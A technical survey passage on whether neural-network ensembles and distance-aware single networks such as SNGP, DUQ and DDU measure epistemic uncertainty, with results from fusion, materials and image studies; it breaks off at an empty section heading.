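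On the naval dataset, all three had an AUROC of at least 0.99. They might still have had log-likelihoods as disastrous as those of 2019, because AUROC depends only on how a method ranks points by their uncertainty. A method can get a perfect score if its uncertainty is higher in the gap but still far too small.

The ordinary ensemble was worst at recognizing gap points but best at predicting the size of its errors. Across familiar and gap points together, the correlation between its uncertainty and its error averaged 0.30, compared with 0.18 for both the ReLU version and the best cosine version.

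## Do ensembles of networks disagree more where data is sparse?

The spread of an ordinary ensemble's predictions was better than chance at identifying bad predictions in gaps in the training data, but it was far from reliable. The spread comes only from the networks' random starting weights, so it is not obvious why it should depend on how much training data is nearby.

A linear model shows how this works. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose x₂ is zero in every training example. The training loss then doesn't depend on w₂, so gradient descent never changes it. Models trained from different random starts end up with almost the same w₁, but each keeps its own starting value of w₂. If those starting values have variance 1, the variance of the predictions is close to x₂². The models agree on inputs like the training examples and disagree more as x₂ moves away from zero.

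In a neural network, by contrast, most weights affect predictions for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so fitting the data also changes predictions elsewhere. Networks with the same architecture and training method may all change in the same way. Regularization can also remove the disagreement. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, pulls every weight towards zero. In the linear example, the data doesn't constrain w₂, so weight decay shrinks it to zero in every model, and the models agree even where they have no data.

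### Keeping the networks apart

*Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a small change to weight decay, which is to pull each network's weights towards their own starting values instead of towards zero. In the linear example, every model then keeps its own w₂. In a later version, Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, draw the target values, called anchors, from the prior on the weights. Network j minimizes

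(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − fⱼ(xᵢ))² + (1/N) Σ (σ²/s²)(θ − a)²

The first sum runs over the N training examples and the second over the weights. Each weight θ has its own anchor a and prior variance s², and σ² is the noise variance.

Pearce and colleagues analysed this method assuming everything is Gaussian. The ensemble then has the correct mean, but its variance is generally too low. For a single weight with prior variance s² and correct posterior variance v, the ensemble's variance is v²/s². With a prior variance of 1, a weight that should have a variance of 0.01 gets 0.0001, and one that should have 0.5 gets 0.25. A weight that the data doesn't constrain at all keeps its correct variance of 1. The method is therefore most overconfident where data is plentiful. Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would correct this, but that requires knowing in advance how tightly the data constrains each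 weight.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) introduced the fixed random functions that Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested on the gap splits. Each ensemble member is the sum of a fixed random function and a trained network, and it trains on its own noisy or resampled copy of the data.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, each sum is an exact sample from the posterior, and anchoring with noisy copies of the data gives the same result. The two methods differ in deep networks, and Osband and colleagues found that the random functions worked significantly better for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They suggest that a prior is easier to enforce on a few outputs than on a huge number of weights.

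An ordinary ensemble can also fail in reinforcement learning. Suppose the system has never received a reward, so every training target is zero. Resampling the data still gives only zeros, so all the networks can fit it by predicting zero everywhere, including in situations the system has never been in. If a different random function is added to each network, the network has to cancel that function in familiar situations. Some networks will then probably predict a reward in an unfamiliar situation, which gives the system a reason to explore it.

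*The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for predictions about several inputs at once, reports that random prior functions were crucial for improving on ordinary deep ensembles. But these functions came from the same process that generated the data, so the ensembles had a correct prior, which is rarely available in practice. With a less suitable prior, such as the random ReLU functions on the gap splits, the gain can be small.

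### A fusion model whose spread tracked its errors

Ordinary ensembles sometimes work well without such additions. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device, the plasma can become unstable and drift vertically into the wall. A detailed simulation takes about three minutes to calculate how quickly the drift grows, which is far too slow for a controller. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to reproduce the simulation's answer in 35 milliseconds. Their dataset combined 10,162 plasma states from experiments on the Alcator C-Mod tokamak with 8,734 synthetic scenarios for a newer one, SPARC.

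In an ensemble of five networks that differed only in their random seeds, the spread of the predictions rose with distance from the centre of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The mean error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the lowest spread and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the highest. Growth rates in the data ranged from 5 to 1,200 per second, so part of the relation between spread and error may arise because both are larger when the growth rate is larger.

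Distance from the centre of the data is also a weak test, because a gap in the middle would count as familiar. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the effect of returning missing data. They trained one version on C-Mod alone and another on both devices, then tested both versions on SPARC cases whose basic parameters overlapped with C-Mod's. They flagged a case as unfamiliar if its spread was more than twice the average on validation data.

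| Training data | Mean spread (per second) | Mean error (per second) | Flagged as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Mod only | 24.3 | 18.7 | 67% |
| C-Mod and SPARC | 7.6 | 8.1 | 12% |

Spread and error both fell, as expected when the missing data is added. But the total amount of data also nearly doubled, so the fall may not be due entirely to the SPARC examples.

Even in this favourable case, the spread did not rise quite enough. Intervals meant to contain the simulation's answer 90% of the time contained it in 89.2% of C-Mod cases, 86.8% of SPARC cases and 81.4% of the most extreme SPARC cases.

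### Carbon crystals under strain

A less favourable result comes from a study that went further outside the training data and used much larger ensembles. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained networks to predict the energy of a group of carbon atoms, and the forces on them, from their positions. The data consisted of 4,788 configurations of graphene, graphite and diamond, with answers from a standard quantum-mechanical calculation. They trained on 90% of these and built four ensembles of 100 models each:

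- A bootstrap ensemble trains each network on a different random resample of the data.
- A dropout ensemble applies Monte Carlo dropout to one trained network.
- A random-initialization ensemble is an ordinary deep ensemble.
- A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at regular intervals late in its training.

On held-out configurations from the same source, all four ensembles had similar errors, and their average spread was about as large as those errors. The main exception was the bootstrap ensemble, which was often overconfident about forces even though its spread correlated most strongly with the error.

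They then compressed and stretched perfect crystals in small steps, changing the atomic spacing by up to 10% in each direction, or 20% for graphene and graphite, and compared the predicted energies with the quantum-mechanical ones. The training data included deliberately strained graphene, but only with strains of up to 3%. This test moves the input steadily away from the training data while the correct energy is still known.

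As the crystals left the range of the training data, the spread of the predictions rose at first, but more slowly than the error. Under stronger compression or stretching, the spread levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ensembles and all three forms of carbon. The results were worst for diamond, where most of the correct energies lay more than one standard deviation from the prediction, and the predicted energy flattened out instead of rising when the crystal was stretched. The training set included 759 diamond configurations, but their atoms' surroundings hardly overlapped with those in the test crystals.

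Kurniawan and colleagues found the same problem with SchNet, a graph network that represents atoms as connected nodes. An ensemble of SchNet networks trained on the same data was also overconfident outside that data, and in some cases the spread of its predictions levelled off.

They looked for a cause in how they had built the ensembles and in the networks themselves. If the members were too similar, switching off more units should have helped. Raising the dropout rate above the original 10% widened the spread for stretched diamond but changed little under compression. At 80%, the network could no longer learn the task and predicted almost the same energy for every spacing.

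Another possible cause of the low spread was the tanh activation. Far from the data, the units might all saturate at its limits of −1 and 1, so that the output stops responding to the input. In strongly compressed graphene, where the spread was low, the last layer's activations had piled up at these limits. At a milder compression, where the spread was higher, they were more varied. But the activations had also piled up near graphene's normal spacing, where training data was plentiful, so saturation is not specific to unfamiliar inputs.

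Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that saturation doesn't fully explain the drop. Their counterexample is not decisive, because the training data would keep the spread low near the normal spacing regardless of the activations. A stronger objection to the saturation explanation is that each saturated network would settle on its own constant output, so the spread would level off rather than fall. Trying other activation functions would be a more direct test, which they leave to future work.

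They also suggest that the networks may lack the information to vary meaningfully so far out, or that ensembles capture epistemic uncertainty poorly there. They tested neither idea, and both describe the failure more than explain it.

The fusion and carbon results are compatible. In both studies, the spread rose as inputs first moved away from the training data, but the carbon study also tested much more extreme ones. Spread can therefore indicate that an input is unfamiliar without indicating how unfamiliar it is. If the spread falls far enough, an extreme input can look familiar.

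### Errors the networks share

An ensemble's spread can stay small while its error grows if the networks all make the same mistake. Write the prediction of network i as

fᵢ = t + b + dᵢ

where t is the correct answer, b is the error common to all the networks and dᵢ is network i's own deviation. The variance across networks depends only on the dᵢ. If the correct answer is 10 and five networks predict 6.9, 7, 7, 7 and 7.1, the standard deviation is about 0.06 and the error is 3. Ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, can share errors in the same way.

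*On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (Kahle and Zipoli, 2022) demonstrates shared errors in a very simple system. Kahle and Zipoli trained eight small networks to predict the energy of two atoms from the distance between them, using ten points from a known curve. Outside the range of those points, all eight deviated from the correct curve in nearly the same way. The direction of the error depended on the activation function. At large distances, tanh networks underestimated the energy and ReLU networks overestimated it, probably because ReLU networks continue the slope of the nearest data.

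They then gave each unit in the network a randomly chosen activation function. This made the networks disagree more at large distances, but they still shared an error at small ones. Sampling the weights with HMC worked best. The uncertainty rose sharply outside the data and moderately in a thinly sampled region within it. However, HMC also had a very broad prior, with a variance of 1,000 for each weight, so the improvement may be due as much to the prior as to the sampling.

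Kahle and Zipoli also tested ensembles of eight networks on more realistic systems. To cover 90% of the errors, they had to multiply the spread by 14 for an aluminium surface, 7.7 for liquid water and 1.4 for benzene. The factor would be about 1.6 if the errors were Gaussian and the spread were correct. A correction factor from one system would therefore be badly wrong for another. The benzene networks also had a different architecture, so it is unclear whether the molecule or the architecture caused the lower factor. For aluminium, no correction factor would have helped much, because choosing configurations with high spread found hardly more large errors than choosing at random.

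The same problem occurs on the oscillating curve that Jiménez and colleagues used, where regularization gave every network the same error in the thinly sampled region. They argue that deep ensembles also miss part of the variance because all the networks train on the same dataset. The spread among the networks therefore doesn't include how much the predictions would change with a different sample from the same source. To measure the full variance, they drew 20 datasets from the known curve and trained ten networks on each.

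| | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across datasets and random starts | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Variance in a deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Variance in a bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Standard deviation in the deep ensemble (approximate) | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Bias of the deep ensemble | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The deep ensemble captured about a sixth of the full variance with 100 points and a third with 500. Resampling the data did not help. The bias, which no measure of spread includes, was larger than the standard deviation in both cases.

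A Bayesian could reject this benchmark for the variance, because a posterior describes what remains uncertain given the one dataset that exists, not how results would vary across datasets. The bias is harder to dismiss. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for it with held-out data or expert knowledge and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. But held-out data is scarce in the same regions as training data, and some estimates are far too high to be lower bounds. In the same experiment with 100 points, HMC gave a variance of 2.13, about 50 times the full variance. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to HMC's failure to learn the curve.

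### Could one larger network do the same?

For classifiers, the spread between networks may add little to what each network's own probabilities show. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) measures the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 − Σp², where p is the probability given to each class. This is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.5 for an even choice between two classes. The uncertainty of an ensemble's averaged prediction equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them, summed over the classes. For example, if one network gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the members' average uncertainty is 0.18, the variance is 0.32 and the total is 0.5.

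One study tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. As expected, the variance among the networks' predictions was higher on images from a different source than on familiar ones. But the variance was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain on average. The differences were either a few percent or not statistically significant. The networks therefore disagreed more on unfamiliar images only to the extent that the individual networks were less certain.

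Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer) of 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Both improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76 on the two test sets. Across many architectures, an ensemble was about as accurate on shifted data as one would expect a single network with the same accuracy on familiar data to be.

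They still regard ensembles as a dependable way to improve a network, because training one large network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. They suspect that their results depend on the networks being large enough to fit their training data completely. Ensembles of larger networks also tend to disagree less. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) develops a theory of ensembles of models that can fit their training data completely, and it also distinguishes the variance of these ensembles from established notions of uncertainty.

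However, the study doesn't show what happens with new classes, because all the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the networks had been trained on. The result isn't inevitable either, since Abe and colleagues found that exact Bayesian inference did give higher variance on unfamiliar inputs after a similar adjustment. In ImageNet experiments by de Jong and colleagues, disagreement did, on average, carry information about missing data.

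The argument also applies less well to regression. A classifier's probabilities express some uncertainty even without an ensemble, but many regression networks output only a number. The fusion network predicts a single growth rate, so a larger version might be more accurate but would still give no estimate of its uncertainty.

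## Does uncertainty shrink with more data and survive in larger models?

If an ensemble's disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, it should fall with more training data, because more examples rule out more of the functions a network could learn. It should rise, or at least not fall, in larger networks, because they can fit the same examples in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) set out both expectations in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* and reported image classifiers that violated them.

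*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that, for simple models, uncertainty measured by mutual information eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. For a coin of unknown bias, it is about 0.72/n bits, or 0.0072 bits after 100 tosses. The proof assumes that the data eventually determines every weight, which is false for neural networks because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

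Experiments on real networks show a less uniform decline. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that epistemic uncertainty usually fell as a power of the number of training images, but at rates that varied with the method and training settings. Epistemic uncertainty rose with more data when they combined Monte Carlo dropout with a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss, and hardly changed when they fine-tuned a language model on growing amounts of text.

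### The "epistemic uncertainty hole"

Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. The average mutual information on test images, a measure of uncertainty, rose as the training set grew to 1,000 images, then fell as it grew further. Misclassified images had clearly higher values than correctly classified ones when the training set was large, but the two groups had similar values when it was small, so the measure could not help identify which predictions were likely to be wrong.

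They then varied the width and training set size of simpler networks with two hidden layers. They estimated uncertainty with ensembles of ten networks and with Monte Carlo dropout. On MNIST, mutual information fell with more training images, as it should, but it also fell with more units. On CIFAR-10, it was highest along a diagonal from small networks with little data to large networks with a lot. The largest networks with the fewest images had low uncertainty when they should have had the highest, and this is the "hole" of the title. The problem was not visible in accuracy, since larger networks were somewhat more accurate for the same training set.

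The hole also affected the detection of unfamiliar images. For networks trained on MNIST, pictures of clothing had higher mutual information than digits at every network size, although for ensembles the gap narrowed as the networks grew. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Fellaji and Pennerath used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot, but detection worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data. They could not explain why the small networks failed, though even exact inference can become more certain about unfamiliar inputs as familiar data accumulates.

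Underfitting may explain part of the hole, since the networks made no extra passes over the smaller training sets. Barely trained networks can all give nearly even probabilities, so their predictions agree. This would explain low mutual information with little data, but not why widening the networks lowered it on MNIST.

A rise in uncertainty with more data isn't always a fault. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a model in which the exact mutual information at one input rises from 0.017 bits after two observations to 0.021 after 32. But those observations all come from a region that doesn't include the input, whereas CIFAR-10 test images come from the same source as the training images.

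An older study, *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), found a more regular pattern, but it measured total uncertainty. It compared six uncertainty methods and a plain network on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10, using between 1 and 5,000 training images per class. All the methods became more confident with more data, although one, which scores an image by its distance from learned class centres, was most uncertain at about 50 images per class rather than at one. The methods also became better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar test images. With few images, most were well calibrated on the training set but badly calibrated on the test set.

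These results are compatible with the hole, because total entropy can fall while the networks' disagreement rises.

### Averaging makes ensembles agree

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation for the effect of size. It starts from an artificial case in which each member of an ensemble is itself the average of m networks. Write the prediction of network i as

fᵢ = μ + dᵢ

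where μ is the average over all possible random starts and dᵢ is the network's own deviation, with variance s². The deviations are independent, so the variance of their sum is m·s². Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², which gives

variance of the average = m·s² / m² = s² / m

No network has seen any new data, yet the members now disagree less. The missing variance, s²(1 − 1/m), is still present inside each group, where a comparison of group averages cannot detect it. With s² = 1:

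| Networks per group | Variance between groups | Variance within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Averaging improves predictions only by reducing the random deviations. Any shared error b remains, so the expected squared error of a group's average is b² + s²/m. When b is zero, disagreement and error fall together, and the lower uncertainty is correct. When b is 3, going from 1 to 64 networks per group cuts the variance from 1 to 0.02 but the expected squared error only from 10 to 9.02.

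Kirsch demonstrated the effect on a regression problem with four noisy points from a sine curve. Each ensemble had ten groups of 1 to 64 small networks. As the groups grew, the uncertainty shrank towards zero, even far from the four points. Ensembles of random forests, which average many decision trees, behaved the same way, so the effect isn't specific to neural networks.

Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 images and divided the networks into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. The average prediction of all 24 is the same for every grouping. But as the groups grew, the mutual information between group and prediction fell on photographs of house numbers, and it gradually became worse at distinguishing those photographs from CIFAR-10 images. Some of the fall comes from having fewer groups, since the mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit when there are only two.

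### Does a wide network average internally?

A layer adds up the outputs of many units, and many vision models average their features over all positions in the image. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may therefore behave like an ensemble of its own parts, which would make an ensemble of wide networks an ensemble of ensembles.

Kirsch tested ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. The second column shows how much higher the average mutual information was for clothing than for digits.

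| Relative width | Difference in mutual information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.835 |
| 8 | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| 32 | 0.099 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.100 | 0.848 |

The difference nearly halved, but detection could still improve slightly, as it did, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A fixed threshold depends on their size, so one chosen for the narrow networks would flag fewer unfamiliar images if reused for the wide ones, whose values are smaller.

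Christensen and colleagues also found that as networks grew from 4 to 41 million parameters, their epistemic uncertainty fell while their accuracy and detection of withheld classes improved. The epistemic share of total uncertainty dropped to about 20%.

They attribute the falling epistemic share partly to arithmetic. Suppose four of five networks give a class a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9. The aleatoric part is 0.09 bits and the epistemic part is 0.05 bits, or 34% of the total. For two classes, they prove that the epistemic part must be the smaller one whenever total uncertainty is low enough. Larger networks are more confident, so more of their predictions have total uncertainty this low. Adding networks loosens the limit. If one network in ten gives 0.9 and the rest give 1, the epistemic share is 42%.

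Kirsch tried to recover the hidden disagreement by extracting smaller networks from a large one. The method selected ten subsets of the weights of a single wide MNIST network, favoring subsets that differed from one another and still fitted the training data. The mutual information of this ensemble came close to that of ten separately trained networks of the same width. But its total entropy was worse at detecting clothing images than the original network's entropy.

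Kirsch removed the final averaging over image positions from pretrained vision models and treated the predictions from different parts of the image as an ensemble. In tests where a model could reject its most uncertain images, this improved accuracy for the convolutional models but worsened calibration. Temperature scaling helped the original models more than the ensembles.

These results are consistent with the hypothesis that wide networks contain ensembles but, as Kirsch acknowledges, don't prove it. The search on MNIST rewarded differences, so it may have created disagreement that played no part in the original network. Different parts of a photograph can also suggest different classes simply because they show different objects.

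Kirsch also suggests that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, whatever their random start. The theory of such networks implies otherwise. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the function that an infinitely wide network reaches under squared-error training:

f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y)

Here f₀ is the network's random function before training, X and Y are the training inputs and answers, and the kernel Θ describes how training at one input changes the output at another. The formula gives Y at the training inputs for every network, but elsewhere part of f₀ generally remains, and that part differs between networks. Widening the networks is therefore not necessarily enough to remove their disagreement where data is missing.

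The effect of model size also depends on the uncertainty method. Rosso and colleagues compared convolutional networks of 12 to 60 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Epistemic uncertainty rose with size under a variational method but not under Monte Carlo dropout. It fell with size in vision transformers.

### Testing uncertainty as information grows

Many studies judge epistemic uncertainty by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't show whether it falls as a model learns more. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification Through Information Growth* (Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on graphs, where a model predicts each node's class from its features and connections. The researchers generated graphs of 500 to 10,000 nodes, with each smaller graph contained in the larger ones, so that a larger graph gave more information about the same process.

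Most of the evidential methods, in which one network outputs a distribution over class probabilities, stayed about equally uncertain as the training data grew. Their training objective includes a setting that fixes how certain they can become, however much data they receive. Uncertainty did not fall consistently in ordinary ensembles of ten networks either. Meneghini and colleagues then trained networks on 25 resampled versions of each graph, with four random starts per version. On one type of graph, epistemic uncertainty fell by between 61% and 94%, depending on the architecture. On the other, it fell clearly for two architectures but weakly and irregularly for the third.

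Doing well on this test did not mean a method was good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. On a real citation network, the evidential method GPN-GD recognized nodes from withheld classes with an AUROC of up to 0.857, although its uncertainty had stayed flat as the synthetic graphs grew. Another method, S-BGCN-K, had become less uncertain as the graphs grew, but its AUROC on the citation network was 0.500, which is chance.

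The failure of ordinary ensembles may be partly specific to graphs. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*) found that graph networks of ordinary size already make nearly the same predictions as one another, and linked this to a shared bias towards smoothing over neighbouring nodes.

### An error or a correct report?

Low disagreement in a large model is correct if the functions that still fit the data agree at that input. In grouped ensembles, the variance between groups correctly indicates how much the average would change if someone trained another group, but not how much the individual functions that fit the data differ.

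The best evidence that a fall in uncertainty can reflect real improvement comes from language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the avoidable part of a model's average prediction loss in two. The first part disappears when several models are combined, so it measures their disagreement. The second remains in the combined prediction, so disagreement does not measure it. Across six series of models, the first part fell by 17% to 37% with each tenfold increase in parameters, while the second fell by 32% to 53%, and faster than the first in every series. Larger models therefore disagreed less, but their disagreement made up a growing share of the avoidable loss. The size of that share depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text itself is.

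The same study also gives an example of low disagreement that reflects no extra knowledge. It predicts that models that share the first half of their training and then continue separately will disagree about 63% less than fully independent models.

Young constructed a case in which the collapse is clearly an error. All the training examples come from place A, where the answers are coin flips. At place B, a hidden factor sets the probability of "yes" to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. Data from A contains no information about the hidden factor, so the correct epistemic uncertainty at B stays at 0.53 bits no matter how much data from A is added. A few examples from B would remove most of that uncertainty.

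Young trained an ensemble of eight networks on this problem, and its mutual information fell from 0.33 to 0.0005 bits during training. Every network learned to predict 0.5 at B, which is the best single prediction there. Total uncertainty stayed high, as it should, but nearly all of it counted as aleatoric, which would wrongly suggest that more data could not help.

Adding data where disagreement has collapsed, as in the band test, can distinguish the two explanations. If training on verified labels from that region substantially reduces the error there, the earlier ensemble underestimated epistemic uncertainty.

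A less demanding check is to change the scale of the random starting weights and keep the data fixed. For linear models with more weights than examples, Young shows that the ensemble's variance is proportional to the square of this scale, so doubling the scale quadruples the apparent uncertainty. If a deep ensemble responds similarly while its errors stay the same, the size of its uncertainty comes largely from the training settings.

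## Can a network be built so that its uncertainty depends on distance from the data?

An ensemble's disagreement depends heavily on random starting weights and training settings, which have little to do with where the data lies. An alternative is to design a single network whose uncertainty depends directly on an input's distance from the training examples. Most of these designs measure distance between features, because distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity, as the Gaussian processes on images showed.

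Distance computed from a network's features fails as a measure of uncertainty if the features discard the difference between a new input and the training data. Suppose each example has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the correct class depends only on x₁. A network can then classify perfectly with the features h(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 100) have the same features, so any score computed from the features is the same for both, even if x₂ never exceeded 3 in training. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent it, because the loss rewards only correct classification.

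### Keeping inputs apart

The remedy in Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, has two parts: hidden layers that roughly preserve distances, and an output layer that responds to distance. The hidden layers should satisfy

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower bound rules out collapse, since the features of (0, 0) and (0, 100) must now be at least 100·L₁ apart. The upper bound keeps tiny changes in the input from causing huge changes in the features.

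Residual networks can meet this condition with little extra computation. Each layer outputs x + g(x), its input plus a correction. To erase x₂, the correction would have to be −x₂, which changes as fast as the input does. If g can change at most half as fast, the corrections for two inputs 100 units apart differ by at most 50, so the outputs are between 50 and 150 apart. More generally, if g changes at most α times as fast as its input, with α below 1, each layer multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α.

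Spectral normalization enforces this limit. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. At every training step, the method estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

The guarantee gets weaker with depth. With α = 0.5, ten layers can multiply a distance by anything from 0.001 to 58. The proof also requires a limit below 1, though in practice the limit is an adjustable setting. It also requires layers that keep the number of dimensions fixed, but a network that turns thousands of pixel values into a few hundred features has to lose some differences between possible images. Liu and colleagues respond that a large reduction in dimensions can still approximately preserve distances, but spectral normalization doesn't guarantee that it will.

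### From features to uncertainty

Liu and colleagues call their method SNGP, for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. It replaces the usual output layer with a Gaussian process that has a squared-exponential kernel on the features, so the variance rises with distance from the features of the training examples. To keep this affordable, SNGP approximates the kernel with 1,024 random cosine functions Φ and applies a Laplace approximation to their output weights. For each class, the inverse covariance of those weights is

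I + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of that class for training example i. Because of the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance does not simply follow the number of nearby examples. An example with a probability of 0.5 counts about 250 times as much as one with 0.999.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained SNGP on CIFAR-10 and tested how well it detected photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. SNGP scored 0.990, an ensemble of ten networks 0.964 and a single ordinary network 0.781. The Gaussian process without spectral normalization scored 0.976. SNGP took about 6 milliseconds per image and the ensemble about 38.

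Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), a method by van Amersfoort and colleagues, learns a centre for each class in feature space and predicts the class with the nearest centre. It uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. DUQ also adds a penalty to discourage collapse. The penalty keeps the gradient of the summed class scores close to a fixed length, so that the output has to respond to some change in the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that this does not constrain directions at right angles to the gradient, so collapse remains mathematically possible.

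On the same pair of datasets, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. An ordinary network scored 0.906, and five networks combined scored 0.933. When DUQ was trained on clothing and tested on digits, the penalty made little difference, raising its AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether these special output layers are necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fits one Gaussian per class to the features of the training data. Low density under this mixture indicates high epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the classifier's prediction estimates aleatoric uncertainty. DUQ cannot separate the two, because an ambiguous image that falls between two centres looks much like an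 unfamiliar one.

The separation helped in active learning. Mukhoti and colleagues used a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples, while selecting examples by entropy never raised accuracy above about 50%.

A density integrates to one, however, so it need not rise when the training set grows with more data of the same kind. It did rise in an experiment with growing subsets of digits, but that increase must have come from changes in the features or the fitted Gaussians, not from the number of examples itself. Density and entropy are also not on a common scale. Mucsányi and colleagues found that adding DDU's two estimates gives a poor measure of total uncertainty because the epistemic one is usually far larger.

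### Later evaluations

The table compares AUROCs from Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) with those from Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark, *probly*, covers 23 methods. In the 2021 columns, the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images showed house numbers or came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. In the 2026 columns, the networks were trained on ImageNet.

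| Method | 2021, house numbers | 2021, CIFAR-100 | 2026, similar images | 2026, dissimilar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | not tested | not tested |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

DDU has done best in later tests. On CIFAR-10 in 2026, it still roughly matched the ensemble, while DUQ and SNGP were slightly worse than a single network. But on ImageNet, DDU was much worse than a single network at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes. Part of the reason may be that Hofman and colleagues started from pretrained ImageNet weights and trained for only 20 more passes, so the features might have collapsed before any constraint was applied. They also tested SNGP on different networks and with a different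 uncertainty measure than the original paper used.

DDU had already performed poorly at this scale in 2021. With a residual network, it scored 0.59 on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool classifiers. An ensemble of three networks scored 0.55, so DDU was better, but not by enough to be useful.

DUQ has also been hard to train, and Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports training it successfully on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet after replacing the gradient penalty with spectral normalization, although DDU remained more stable. In 2026, Hofman and colleagues tested active learning on a tabular dataset of measurements of printed letters. Average accuracy was 20% for DUQ and 29% for SNGP, compared with 93% for an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples.

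It is unclear how much of DDU's success comes from spectral normalization. With VGG-16, a network that has neither residual connections nor spectral normalization, the densities of familiar digits and unfamiliar clothing overlapped. But that comparison removes both at once, and Mukhoti and colleagues note that residual connections alone make a network more sensitive to its input. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes checking for collapse directly with measures of neural collapse, the tendency of trained classifiers to give all inputs of a class nearly identical features.

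### Training on perturbed inputs

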